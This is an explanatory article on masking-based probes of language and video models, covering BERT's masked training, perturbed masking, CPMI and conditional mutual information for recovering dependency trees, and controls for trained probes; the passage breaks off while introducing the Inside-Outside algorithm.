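# Masking-based probes for language and multimodal models: what they reveal and what they miss

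## Filling in hidden input as a test of what a model has learned

A masking-based probe tests what a machine-learning model has learned. A researcher hides part of the model's input, or cuts off part of its internal computation, and observes how well the model restores the missing part or how far its predictions shift. The method reuses a common training exercise for models of text, images and video, in which the model predicts a hidden piece of the input from the visible pieces. Wilson Taylor proposed this exercise in 1953 as a way to measure how readable a text is, and called it the cloze procedure.

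Nearly all these models are transformers, neural networks that work on a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word in text, or a small block of pixels in video. The network has a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every position in the sequence. This vector is called an activation, or internal representation. Attention is the step that brings information from the vectors at other positions into the vector at a given position, and the network's design determines which other positions it can use. A language model uses the activation from the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The smaller version of the language model *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 12 layers, 768 numbers in each vector and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

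### Hiding words

BERT is a masked language model: it trains by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Devlin and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "my dog is hairy". The training program replaces "hairy" with a special mask token, and the model assigns a probability to each token that might stand there. Training then adjusts the network so that "hairy" becomes more probable. Over a whole collection of text the quantity to minimise is

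$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})\Big]$$

where $x$ is a passage, $M$ the set of positions chosen for prediction and $\tilde{x}$ the passage as the model receives it. A probability of 0.5 on the right word costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Visible words outside $M$ cost nothing. The model also predicts each hidden word independently of the others, so if two neighbouring words are missing it does not fit its guess for one to its guess for the other.

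Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random. Of those, 80% became the mask token, 10% became a random token ("my dog is apple") and 10% stayed the same, and the model had to predict the original in every case. They used this 80/10/10 rule because the mask token never appears in the ordinary text the model is later used on. Under the rule, the input doesn't show which words the model must predict or which ones are wrong, so the model has to maintain a usable representation at every position. The benefit is doubtful, because Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* that models usually did worse under the rule than with plain mask tokens.

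The same experiments show that a model can reconstruct hidden input badly and still have learned a good deal. Wettig and colleagues trained large models at several masking rates and measured perplexity on the hidden words, which rises as predictions get worse. Perplexity was 17.7 with 15% of the tokens hidden and 1,141 with 80% hidden. The models were then trained further on a standard inference task, in which a model must classify whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 84.2% after masking at 15% and only slightly lower, 80.8%, after masking at 80%, while a network that started from random weights reached 61.5%. A model that has learned a good deal can still reconstruct badly because the few words left visible may not determine the missing ones.

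Researchers have not settled on a masking rate. Wettig and colleagues found that 40% worked best for their large models and 15% for their smallest, but *UltraBERT* (2026) objects that such findings rest on training runs of 10 to 100 billion tokens, where the effect of the rate is hard to separate from the speed of learning. *mmBERT* (2025) trains a multilingual model with 30% of tokens hidden at first, then 15%, and finally 5%. The rate matters for a probe because a long passage with a single hidden word may be an input that the model seldom saw in training.

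### Hiding patches of a video

A video model might be trained on a three-second clip of a hand pushing a cup across a table. The model cuts the clip into blocks, called tokens, which typically cover 16 by 16 pixels across two consecutive frames. At that size, 16 frames at a resolution of 224 by 224 give 1,568 tokens. If the training program hides 90% of them, the model has to predict the rest from the about 157 that remain.

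Tong, Song and colleagues (2022), in *VideoMAE*, have the model predict pixels. With $\Omega$ for the set of hidden tokens, $I$ for the true clip and $\hat{I}$ for the restored one, the loss is the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{p \in \Omega} |I(p) - \hat{I}(p)|^2$$

The masking rate is high because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a model can often fill a hole by copying the same patch from the frame before or after. Text has this problem to a lesser degree. Tong and colleagues therefore hide the same patches in every frame, which they call tube masking, so that anything that stays still behind the mask is never visible. After fine-tuning on a benchmark of 174 kinds of motion, a model trained with 90% tube masking scored 69.6%, compared with 68.3% when the same share of patches was masked at random and 61.5% when 14 of the 16 frames were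 hidden whole.

Other models predict learned features instead of pixels. In V-JEPA, which Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, introduced, an encoder $E_\theta$ processes the visible part $x$, and a predictor $P_\phi$, told the positions $\Delta_y$ of the hidden part $y$, estimates what the encoder would have computed there:

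$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \lVert P_\phi(E_\theta(x), \Delta_y) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar{E}_\theta(y)) \rVert_1$$

Without safeguards, this objective has a useless solution in which the encoder outputs the same vector for every input and the error drops to zero. To prevent that, the target comes from $\bar{E}_\theta$, a slowly updated average of the encoder, and the stop-gradient operation $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps training from adjusting the target to match the prediction. The argument for predicting features instead of pixels is that a model predicting pixels must use capacity on unpredictable detail. When Bardes and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models and froze them, feature prediction led by 73.7% to 68.6% on Kinetics-400, a benchmark of human actions, many of which can be recognized from the objects in view. On the motion benchmark the scores were nearly equal, at 66.2% for features and 66.0%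 for pixels.

The successor model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) was trained on more than a million hours of video, and its loss still covered only the hidden patches. *TrackMAE* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that scoring visible patches too could allow leaks and shortcuts. However, *Human-JEPA* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2.1 adds a second loss on visible patches.

The choice of target affects what a later test can measure. Researchers can compare restored pixels directly with the real clip. An error in feature space is a distance in a space the model learned, so the errors of two models may not be on the same scale. Pixel restoration can also mislead. *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023) reports that when the mask covers an object in a picture, an image model of this type fills in a plausible background. The visible parts of the picture gave no sign of an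 object, so its absence from the result is no evidence that the model cannot represent one.

### Trained probes and the objection to them

The training objective of filling in hidden input can also test what a model has learned, because doing it well depends on regularities in the data. In "the dogs in the yard ___ barking", a model that reliably gives a higher probability to "are" than to "is" must be using something that tracks whether "dogs", not "yard", is singular or plural. The researcher chooses a sentence in which only the regularity of interest determines the answer, then compares two probabilities that the model already computes.

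The usual alternative is a trained probe, a small classifier fitted on the model's activations to predict a labelled property such as the part of speech of each word. If the classifier succeeds, the researcher concludes that the activations encode the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether the classifier might simply have learned the task from its labelled examples. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same each time the word occurred, and trained the classifier on those labels as well. They call the difference between the real score and the random one selectivity. On activations from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, the results for part of speech were:

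| Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two classifiers are practically equal on real labels, but the larger one could also memorise random labels. When the task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, it did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). The comparison between layers also depended on the measure used, as ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy on part of speech while its second gave higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents part of speech better. Belinkov (2021) adds in *Probing Classifiers* that classifiers recover a good deal of information even from the activations of networks with random weights.

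The random-label control also has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Critics question whether the probe alone is responsible for success on random labels. Each random label depends on which word is present, so an activation that identifies the word already provides much of the information needed to predict the label.

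The objection is therefore a reason to run controls, as recent work does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents selectivity as the standard check. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on synthetic tasks such as matching brackets. Probes trained on the real labels reached 100%, while those trained on shuffled labels stayed at the baseline of about 24%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) ran a stricter control on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, shuffling labels only among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning. All 50 of its main probes still beat their controls, so memorisation cannot account for either paper's results.

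Even a well-controlled probing classifier shows only that information is decodable, "not that the model uses it" (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). Masking-based probes instead use the model's own predictions. *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a probe specifically to avoid added parameters, so that any knowledge of grammar it found could not come from a classifier. Researchers still have to choose, among other things, what to hide and how to score the result.

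### Three operations, and the models that allow them

The simplest test hides one part of the input and scores how well the model restores it. Hiding each word of a sentence in turn and adding up the log probabilities of the hidden words gives a score for the whole sentence, called a pseudo-log-likelihood. Wettig and colleagues used this score to test models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. Models trained with 80% of their input hidden were on average 90% as accurate as those trained with 15% hidden.

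Masking can also measure how much a model's prediction for one part of the input depends on another part. In "my dog is hairy", the researcher hides "hairy" and records the model's prediction for it, then hides "dog" as well and records how much the prediction changes. Wu and colleagues do this for every pair of words and collect the results in a table called the impact matrix.

A researcher can also leave the input whole and block a path inside the network. Attention knockout does this by setting the attention from one position to another to zero at chosen layers. This can give a different result from hiding the word. If the position of "hairy" can no longer attend to the position of "dog", information about the dog may still reach it through the position of "is", which attended to "dog" at an earlier layer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues,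 2025) groups masking-based attribution with methods for explaining why a model made one particular decision, and studies of information flow with methods for explaining how it solves a whole class of problems.

| Type of model | Score a restored part | Hide a second part, measure the change | Block a path inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked language model | Yes, by design | Yes | Yes |
| Left-to-right language model | Only through a prompt | Yes, for earlier words acting on later ones | Yes |
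| Masked diffusion language model | Yes, by design | Yes | Yes |
| Masked video predictor | Yes, in pixels or features | Yes | Yes, if it is a transformer |
| Video-language model | Not for the video; the output is text | Yes, through the change in the answer | Yes |

Left-to-right models, the type behind most chatbots, need the most care. They train on $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, the probability of each token given the ones before it, and cannot attend to later tokens. Given "my ___ is hairy", such a model has read only "my" when it reaches the gap. A researcher can put the whole sentence into a prompt and ask for the missing word, but then the score also depends on how well the model follows the instruction. A researcher can also retrain the model to fill gaps, but the probe then tests the altered model rather than the original. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*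 (2026) turned a small Gemma 3 model into a masked one by removing the restriction on its attention, adding a mask token to its vocabulary and training it with 30% of the tokens hidden.

Masked diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. Madsen and colleagues write their loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDM}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,x,x_t}\Big[\frac{1}{|M(x_t)|}\sum_{i \in M(x_t)} -\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x_t)\Big]$$

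which is BERT's loss averaged over the hidden positions $M(x_t)$, with one substantial difference. Each token is hidden with probability $t$, and $t$ varies between 0 and 1 in the course of training. A passage with one blank and a passage that is nearly all blanks both fall within what the model has practised. Not all such models read freely in both directions, however. The one that Madsen and colleagues built reads both ways within a block of text but cannot look ahead to later blocks.

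According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a video-language model uses a video encoder to turn frames into features and a connector to pass these to a language model as a series of embeddings. A researcher can therefore intervene on the frames, the embeddings, or the attention between the text and the video.

### Two questions to ask of every result

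A model may fill in hidden input correctly without using what the test is meant to measure. Wettig and colleagues give the example of a blank followed by "Kong", which any model fills with "Hong" regardless of the rest of the sentence. BERT's training program hid pieces of words without regard to word boundaries, so a model could guess a missing piece from the rest of the word. Wu, Chen and colleagues hide all the pieces of a word together to get a measurement for whole words, which also removes this shortcut. In video, a model can copy the hidden content from the next frame if it is unmasked there. When asked a question about a video, a model may rely on its language prior, guessing the answer from the wording of the question without using the video.

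Masking can also affect a model's predictions in ways unrelated to the information it removes. A mask token is itself an input, deleting a word moves its neighbours closer together, and the model may process a blackened patch as a black object. Any of these can shift predictions systematically in one direction, an effect known as missingness bias, and a researcher may mistake the shift for evidence that the hidden part was important. Training on masked inputs only partly prevents this. V-JEPA's encoder, for example, was trained on clips with most tokens dropped, so clips with blackened patches are still unfamiliar to it.

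## Hiding two words to measure how one affects the other

Wu and colleagues call their procedure for filling the impact matrix "perturbed masking". They assumed that the strongest effects would be between grammatically connected words, so they hoped to recover a sentence's grammatical structure from the matrix.

### Building the impact matrix

Suppose a researcher wants the effect of "theory" on "realistic" in the sentence "That theory is realistic".

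1. Replace "realistic" with the mask token, run BERT, and keep the vector it computes at that position.
2. Replace "theory" with the mask token as well, run BERT again, and keep the new vector at the position of "realistic".
3. Measure how far the vector has moved.

"Realistic" has to stay hidden in both runs. If it were visible, BERT could copy it from the input, and the loss of "theory" might make little difference. With $H(\mathbf{x}\setminus\{x_i\})_i$ for the vector at position $i$ when word $x_i$ is hidden, the impact of word $x_j$ on word $x_i$ is

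$$f(x_i, x_j) = d\big(H(\mathbf{x}\setminus\{x_i\})_i,\; H(\mathbf{x}\setminus\{x_i, x_j\})_i\big)$$

Wu and colleagues tried two versions of the distance $d$. The first, Dist, is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two vectors. The second, Prob, is the drop in the probability of the original word:

$$d_{\text{Prob}} = p(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}\setminus\{x_i\}) - p(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}\setminus\{x_i, x_j\})$$

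Prob depends on the probability of a single entry in the vocabulary. If hiding "theory" made "delicious" and "locked" far more probable but did not change the probability of "realistic", Prob would be zero, while Dist would probably be large.

Filling the matrix for a sentence of $T$ words takes $T$ runs with one word hidden and $T(T-1)/2$ runs with two. Each run with two hidden words is used for two entries, because BERT computes a vector at both positions. The total is 10 runs for the four-word example and 210 for a 20-word sentence.

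### From the matrix to a tree

Dependency grammar describes a sentence as a tree in which every word except one, the root, depends on another word, its head. Under the widely used Universal Dependencies scheme, "realistic" is the root of the example, "theory" and "is" depend on "realistic", and "That" depends on "theory". An algorithm can turn an impact matrix into such a tree by finding the tree whose links have the highest total impact. Wu and colleagues used Eisner's algorithm, which is limited to trees whose links do not cross when drawn above the sentence, and the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm, which allows crossings.

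The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that have the same head in the recovered tree as in a reference tree made by linguists. The undirected version, UUAS, is the share of reference links that the recovered tree also contains, ignoring which word in each pair is the head. A tree that joins each word to the next, regardless of what the words are, would contain two of the example's three links, "That"–"theory" and "is"–"realistic", but miss "theory"–"realistic", giving a UUAS of 0.67. Probes have to beat this baseline because English has many links between neighbouring words.

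Wu and colleagues tested BERT on WSJ10-U, a collection of 7,422 short newspaper sentences, and PUD, a collection of 1,000 sentences of ordinary length. They gave every method, including the baselines, the correct root of each sentence, and acknowledge that this may raise the scores slightly. In the right-chain baseline, each word takes the next word as its head.

| UAS | WSJ10-U | PUD |
|---|---|---|
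| Dist, no crossing links | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Prob, no crossing links | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Dist, crossing links allowed | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| Right-chain baseline | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Left-chain baseline | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| BERT with random weights, Dist or Prob | 16.9 | 10.2 |

The same procedure on a BERT with random weights scores far lower, so training must account for most of the difference. It is harder to tell whether training taught BERT much grammar. Only one of the three variants beats the right-chain on PUD, by 6.7 points, and the researchers built a fact about English sentences into that variant by banning crossing links. Without the ban, its score falls by 8.5 points, to below the right-chain baseline. A probe without trained parameters can therefore still contain assumptions about grammar. Wu and colleagues conclude that the relations BERT learned are mostly simple and local.

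BERT's lead over the right-chain baseline grows when the score ignores the direction of dependencies. On PUD, BERT's undirected score (UUAS) is 52.1, compared with 39.9 for the right-chain. Some of the differences in direction are due to annotation conventions. In "It closed on Sunday", the BERT tree makes "on" the head of "on Sunday", as some other annotation schemes do, while the reference tree makes "Sunday" the head.

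### Phrases, documents and a practical test

An algorithm can also use the same matrix to divide a sentence into phrases. It looks for the split that leaves high average impact within each part and low impact between the parts, then splits each part again until only single words remain. On PTB23, a standard set of newspaper sentences, its phrases matched the reference phrases with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 42.1, compared with 39.8 for a baseline that always splits off the first word. Wu and colleagues had built a preference for this right-branching shape into their algorithm to match earlier parsers. Without that preference, the score fell by 0.9, leaving a lead of 1.4 over the baseline.

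BERT's trees beat the right-branching baseline on some types of phrase but not others. They recovered 44.6% of noun phrases, compared with the baseline's 25.0%, but only 47.0% of verb phrases, compared with 71.8%. Wu and colleagues single out subordinate clauses, where BERT recovered 51.9% and a purpose-built parser about 15%, but the baseline recovered 68.8%.

The method can also be applied to whole documents by hiding spans of text instead of words. It was tested on recovering which clause depends on which in a set of scientific abstracts. BERT scored 34.2 or 34.4, depending on the tree algorithm. BERT with random weights scored only 6.3, but simply attaching each span to the one before it scored 41.5. Even for neighbouring spans, where BERT did best, it reached at most 63.8%, compared with 79.5% for this baseline.

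Reviewers objected that such scores were underwhelming. Wu and colleagues replied that nothing guarantees a match between BERT's structure and one designed by linguists, and that their scores are a lower bound on what BERT has learned. They also tested the trees on a practical task, using a sentiment classifier that gives more weight to words that are close together in a tree. On restaurant reviews, the classifier was 81.21% accurate with BERT's trees, 80.98% with a conventional parser's trees and 80.82% with chains. On laptop reviews, the figures were 75.99%, 76.08% and 74.39%. The task provides little evidence about which tree is right, because chains ignore the words and still come within 0.2 to 1.7 points of the other trees.

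Later surveys describe the result more favorably. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) says the trees are recovered "with high accuracy", but the method finds the wrong head for 58% of the words in PUD. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) still cites the result as showing that BERT encodes "rich syntactic structures".

### Measuring the effect as information

Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, used nearly the same procedure to ask a narrower question: are words that strongly predict each other also the words that grammar links? Their measure, contextualized pointwise mutual information (CPMI), is a log ratio:

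$$\text{CPMI}(w_i; w_j) = \log \frac{p(w_i \mid W_{-i})}{p(w_i \mid W_{-i,j})}$$

Here $W_{-i}$ is the sentence with $w_i$ hidden, and $W_{-i,j}$ is the sentence with both $w_i$ and $w_j$ hidden. The example sentence "That theory is realistic" comes from the paper, but the probabilities here are invented. Suppose BERT gives "realistic" a probability of 0.02 when "theory" is visible and 0.005 when it is hidden. The CPMI is then $\ln(0.02/0.005) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, which means "realistic" is four times as probable when "theory" is visible.

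Prob would be 0.015 for this effect, and also for a word whose probability went from 0.585 to 0.60, where the CPMI is only about 0.03. Taking the ratio prevents easily guessed words from dominating the matrix. CPMI is negative when seeing one word makes the other less probable.

Pointwise mutual information is symmetric, so the effect of "theory" on "realistic" should equal the effect of "realistic" on "theory". But a masked language model learns its predictions for each position separately, and its training doesn't force the two values to agree. Hoover and colleagues add them to get one score per pair, then extract the tree with the highest total, mostly with Eisner's algorithm and without supplying the root.

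On 1,700 newspaper sentences, the trees from seven masked or similarly trained models reached a UUAS between 0.38 and 0.48. Joining each word to the next gave 0.49.

| | UUAS | Adjacent links found | Non-adjacent links found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent words joined | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0 |
| DistilBERT | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| BERT large | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| BERT base | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| XLNet base | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
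| Word2Vec | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Random tree | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

Word2Vec, an older model, gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so the gap between it and BERT shows the benefit of context. BERT large got most of its overall score from links between adjacent words, as the last column shows. It found four in five of those links but barely beat random trees on longer ones. About 49% of the reference links join adjacent words, compared with 72% of the links in BERT base's trees. XLNet, which trains by predicting words in random orders, relies less on adjacent words and did slightly better on longer links.

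Results in other languages were similar. With a multilingual BERT, CPMI trees scored 0.04 higher than the adjacent chain in German and 0.09 lower in Korean. Using the absolute value of each CPMI, which also connects words that make each other less likely, raised the English scores by about 0.02. Hoover and colleagues did not adopt this version, because their hypothesis concerned words that tend to occur together.

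The evidence suggests that weak language models are not the reason for the poor trees. A sentence's score was almost unrelated to how well the model predicted that sentence. In a BERT trained from scratch, UUAS peaked after 100,000 training steps, while predictions kept improving until about a million. Teaching a model grammar directly also made little difference. With a version of CPMI that uses only the preceding words, a small left-to-right model trained partly to reconstruct reference trees scored 0.45, and an ordinary one scored 0.44. Hoover and colleagues conclude that statistical dependence, as these models estimate it, does not predict grammatical dependence well.

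### Averaging over the words that might have been there

Zhang and Hashimoto (2021) give a more favourable interpretation in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*. Most masks in BERT's training hide words that have nothing to do with the tasks people later use it for, yet the training helps with those tasks. Zhang and Hashimoto argue that this is because predicting each word from all the others teaches a model which words depend directly on which.

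The argument begins with why simple co-occurrence misleads. In an article about birds, "nests" and "feathers" are both likely, so they appear to depend on each other even when no grammatical link connects them. Both depend on the topic. Once the rest of the sentence has revealed the topic, seeing "nests" should say little more about "feathers", and whatever dependence remains is more likely to be direct. Zhang and Hashimoto therefore use conditional mutual information, where $c$ is the rest of the sentence:

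$$I(X_i; X_j \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{x_i, x_j}\left[\log \frac{p(x_i \mid x_j, c)}{p(x_i \mid c)}\right]$$

They prove that a hidden topic $Z$ can inflate this quantity by at most $2H(Z \mid c)$, twice the uncertainty about the topic that remains after reading $c$. They also prove an upper bound on the error in a model's estimate, and masked training lowers this bound. So a model that predicts hidden words well should also estimate the dependence between them well.

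The expression in square brackets is the CPMI for one pair of words. Conditional mutual information is the average CPMI over all the words that could fill the two positions, weighted by their probability. For "theory" and "realistic", it measures how much the choice of noun generally affects the choice of adjective, so an unusual pairing in one sentence has less influence. Computing the average requires sample pairs, which Zhang and Hashimoto draw from BERT. They hide both words, have BERT fill one position and then the other, and repeat this for 2,000 steps. The proof about errors assumes that the samples come from real text, so the estimate also depends on BERT's samples resembling real text.

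Both groups tested the same 389 newspaper sentences of at most ten words, and their results for the simpler measure are nearly the same. The comparison below uses trees that may contain crossing links.

| UUAS, sentences of at most ten words | Hoover and colleagues | Zhang and Hashimoto |
|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 29 | 28.5 |
| Adjacent words joined | 53 | 54.1 |
| CPMI, BERT base | 51 | 52.4 |
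| Conditional mutual information, BERT base | not tested | 58.7 |

The groups therefore agree that CPMI does no better than a chain. Averaging adds 6.3 points. This puts BERT 4.6 points ahead of the chain and 2.8 ahead of a 2004 parser that learns from word classes. On 200 longer sentences, with a mean length of 24 words, conditional mutual information scored 50.6, the chain 47.7 and CPMI 44.8.

Wu and colleagues had found a gap of similar size between Dist and Prob, at 58.6 and 52.7 on short sentences. Their score counts direction, so the figures are not comparable with those above, but the pattern is the same. Dist and conditional mutual information, which reflect changes in the whole prediction, recover more grammar than Prob and CPMI, which depend only on the word that actually occurred. The negative result in Hoover and colleagues is therefore partly due to their choice of measure. Hoover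 and colleagues would dispute how much this matters, since they describe Zhang and Hashimoto's scores as close to the adjacent baseline and see little prospect of parsing sentences this way. A lead of three to five points, with 41% to 49% of the links still missing, supports their caution.

### Errors, or a different definition of dependence

Zhang and Hashimoto argue that some of the missing links reflect a different meaning of dependence rather than errors. In one of their sentences, "or" stands between two nouns, and the reference tree links it to the first noun. BERT's tree links "or" to "either", the word that makes it predictable.

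The results for individual relations give this argument some support. Conditional mutual information found 59.0% of the links between a verb and its direct object, compared with 30.3% for the chain. A verb restricts what its object can be, so the two words are linked statistically as well as grammatically. The method also found 43.4% of the links between joined items such as "A" and "B", compared with 7.6% for the chain. It did worse than the chain on coordinating words such as "or" (31.4% against 41.1%), where annotation schemes differ, and on the parts of compound numbers (50.6% against 92.6%).

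If convention explains many of the missing links, a different convention should raise the score. Jian and Reddy (2022), in *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, tested this on trees extracted from BERT's attention weights. The same trees had a UUAS of 46.4 under Universal Dependencies and 59.0 under a scheme that differs mainly in treating function words, such as "that" and "on", as heads. This gain of 12.6 points is larger than the overall lead of conditional mutual information over the chain, which was 4.6 points on short sentences and 2.9 on longer ones.

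It is less clear that the gain means BERT matches grammar more closely. In "That theory is realistic", the second scheme links "theory" to "is" and "is" to "realistic", so a baseline that simply links adjacent words gets all three links right instead of two. Jian and Reddy's comparison of the two schemes does not include this baseline, whose score may well have risen too. They also note that an earlier study with a trained probe found that BERT fit the first scheme better.

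Some words are linked under any grammatical scheme, such as "pilot" and "cooks" in "The pilot that the minister likes cooks". Jian and Reddy took 1,000 sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, and counted how often each method linked the two. Trees from conditional mutual information linked them in 8.9% of sentences like the pilot example and 1.9% of sentences like "The customer that hates the skater swims". Trees from attention weights linked them in 71.1% and 54.7%, respectively.

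These failures probably occur because knowing that the subject is a pilot does little to predict "cooks", so the statistical link is weak although the grammatical one is strong. Differences of definition cannot explain them. Nor can ignorance of grammar, since BERT's attention weights contained the grammatical link, and earlier tests cited by Wu and colleagues found that BERT generally makes verbs agree with distant subjects. A low tree score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks grammar. Hoover and colleagues' reading is more plausible here, as long as it is limited to statistical dependence.

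Trained probes have similar limits on newer models. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they become less accurate as grammatical links get longer and more deeply nested, while the predictability of the words makes little difference. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that the UUAS of trained probes on a range of models did not predict how well those models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, even for subject-verb agreement.

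### Grammar or meaning

Even when a probe links the correct two words, the link may have little to do with grammar. Hoover and colleagues compare a sentence about ravens that "flew out of their nests" with the same sentence about pigs. The grammar is identical, but "ravens" makes "flew" more likely and "pigs" does not. A probe may therefore link "ravens" to "flew" because the model has learned that birds fly.

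Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, measured this confusion in trained probes. They took sentences with reference trees and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had suitable endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". "The pilot cooks" might become "The flomp grells". The reference tree stays the same, so a probe that relies only on grammar should do equally well on both versions. They trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences and tested them on the altered ones, using BERT, RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) and GPT-2 (a left-to-right model).

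Every model did worse on nonsense sentences. With one probe, UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average, although BERT stayed 20.4 points ahead of a baseline without context. The other probe predicts how many links separate two words and is scored by rank correlation. On that score, BERT's lead over a baseline that uses only sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 (53%), and GPT-2 fell below a simple chain baseline. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about how much grammar the models have learned, because the probes were trained on normal sentences and may have picked up cues from meaning that the models' activations also contain.

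The finding does not apply directly to perturbed masking or CPMI. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell define a probe as a trained model and test only trained ones, whereas these two methods train no probe and so cannot learn shortcuts from labelled sentences. The language model's own predictions can still introduce the confusion of grammar with meaning. CPMI is especially vulnerable to this because its value depends on which two words occur.

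Two experiments suggest how much this matters. In one, Hoover and colleagues replaced the probability of a hidden word with the probability of its part of speech, so that "realistic" counted only as an adjective. If meaning had been obscuring grammar, the trees should have improved, but the best score was 0.48, no better than before. The test was imperfect because the visible words kept their meanings and a small trained classifier had to supply the parts of speech.

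Jian and Reddy instead had BERT suggest replacements of the same word class for each position, so that "kids run" might become "girls run", and averaged the attention weights over the resulting sentences. Averaging should weaken links that depend on particular words while preserving those that depend on grammar. With ten replacements per word, the share of subject–verb links found across a relative clause rose from 71.1% to 79.5% in the first type of sentence and from 54.7% to 63.0% in the second. On ordinary text the gain was only 2.1 points. Word meaning does interfere, but removing some of it doesn't resolve most of the disagreement with reference trees. The same averaging could be applied to an impact matrix, since it works with any score for pairs of words.

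### Pairwise dependence in masked diffusion models

Work on masked diffusion language models has revived the impact matrix to guide parallel decoding. These models can fill several positions at once, but they choose each word independently, so two words that depend on each other may clash. *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a matrix whose entries are the expected change in the prediction at one hidden position when another is revealed. This reverses perturbed masking, since it starts with both positions hidden and reveals one.

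In *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models*, Wang, Sharma and Li (2026) calculate conditional mutual information without drawing samples. They run the model once to get the uncertainty at every hidden position. They then put each possible value into each position in turn, run the model again each time, and record how much the uncertainty at the other positions falls on average. For $N$ positions and $|V|$ possible values, this takes $1 + N \cdot |V|$ runs. A blank Sudoku grid needs 730 runs. A sentence of 20 tokens with BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 would need 600,001, while perturbed masking would need 210.

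They avoid most of this computation by training a small network to predict the whole matrix from the model's activations in a single run. This network is a trained probe, but it learns from the model's own predictions rather than from linguists' labels. In their Sudoku example, the digit 1 has to go in one of two cells in the bottom row, and the model's predictions for those cells are strongly dependent, as the rules require.

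On 1,000 hard puzzles, filling cells together only when the estimated dependence between them was low solved 63.6% in about 15 runs per puzzle. Filling one cell at a time solved 61.6% in about 54 runs, and filling four at a time regardless of dependence solved 52.4% in about 15. A rival method that uses only each cell's uncertainty solved 61.0%, also in about 15 runs, which is 26 fewer puzzles than the method using pairwise estimates.

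## Checking recovered dependencies against data with known structure

When a probe's tree for an English sentence differs from the reference tree, the probe may have failed, the model may never have learned the structure, or the reference may describe something else. We cannot distinguish these explanations using natural text, because the reference is partly a convention. Jian and Reddy's trees scored 12.6 points higher when only the annotation scheme changed.

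Artificial data removes the third explanation. If researchers write the rules that generate the data, they know which parts constrain which. They can often also calculate the best possible predictions and use them to check whether the model learned the rules. However, a model trained on artificial data may work differently from one trained on English.

### Sentences generated from a grammar

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, trained masked language models on ten million sentences generated from a probabilistic context-free grammar. Such a grammar is a list of rules, each with a probability, for replacing a symbol with two others or with a word. For example, a rule might replace "noun phrase" with "article" and "noun" 60% of the time. Generation starts from a root symbol and applies rules until only words remain. The sentence's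 parse tree is the record of these replacements.

Zhao and colleagues took their rules and probabilities from parsed English newspaper text. The generated sentences have English-like structure but no coherent meaning, because each word depends only on the symbol it replaces. A probe therefore can't use facts about the world, such as that ravens fly and pigs don't, to find the tree.

The standard method for working backwards from a sentence to its structure is the Inside-Outside algorithm, which calculates two probabilities for every symbol $A$ and every span of words from position $i$ to position $j$. The inside probability $\alpha_A(i,j)$ is the chance that $A$ expands into exactly those words. The algorithm starts with single words and builds up to longer spans by trying every rule and every place to split the span:

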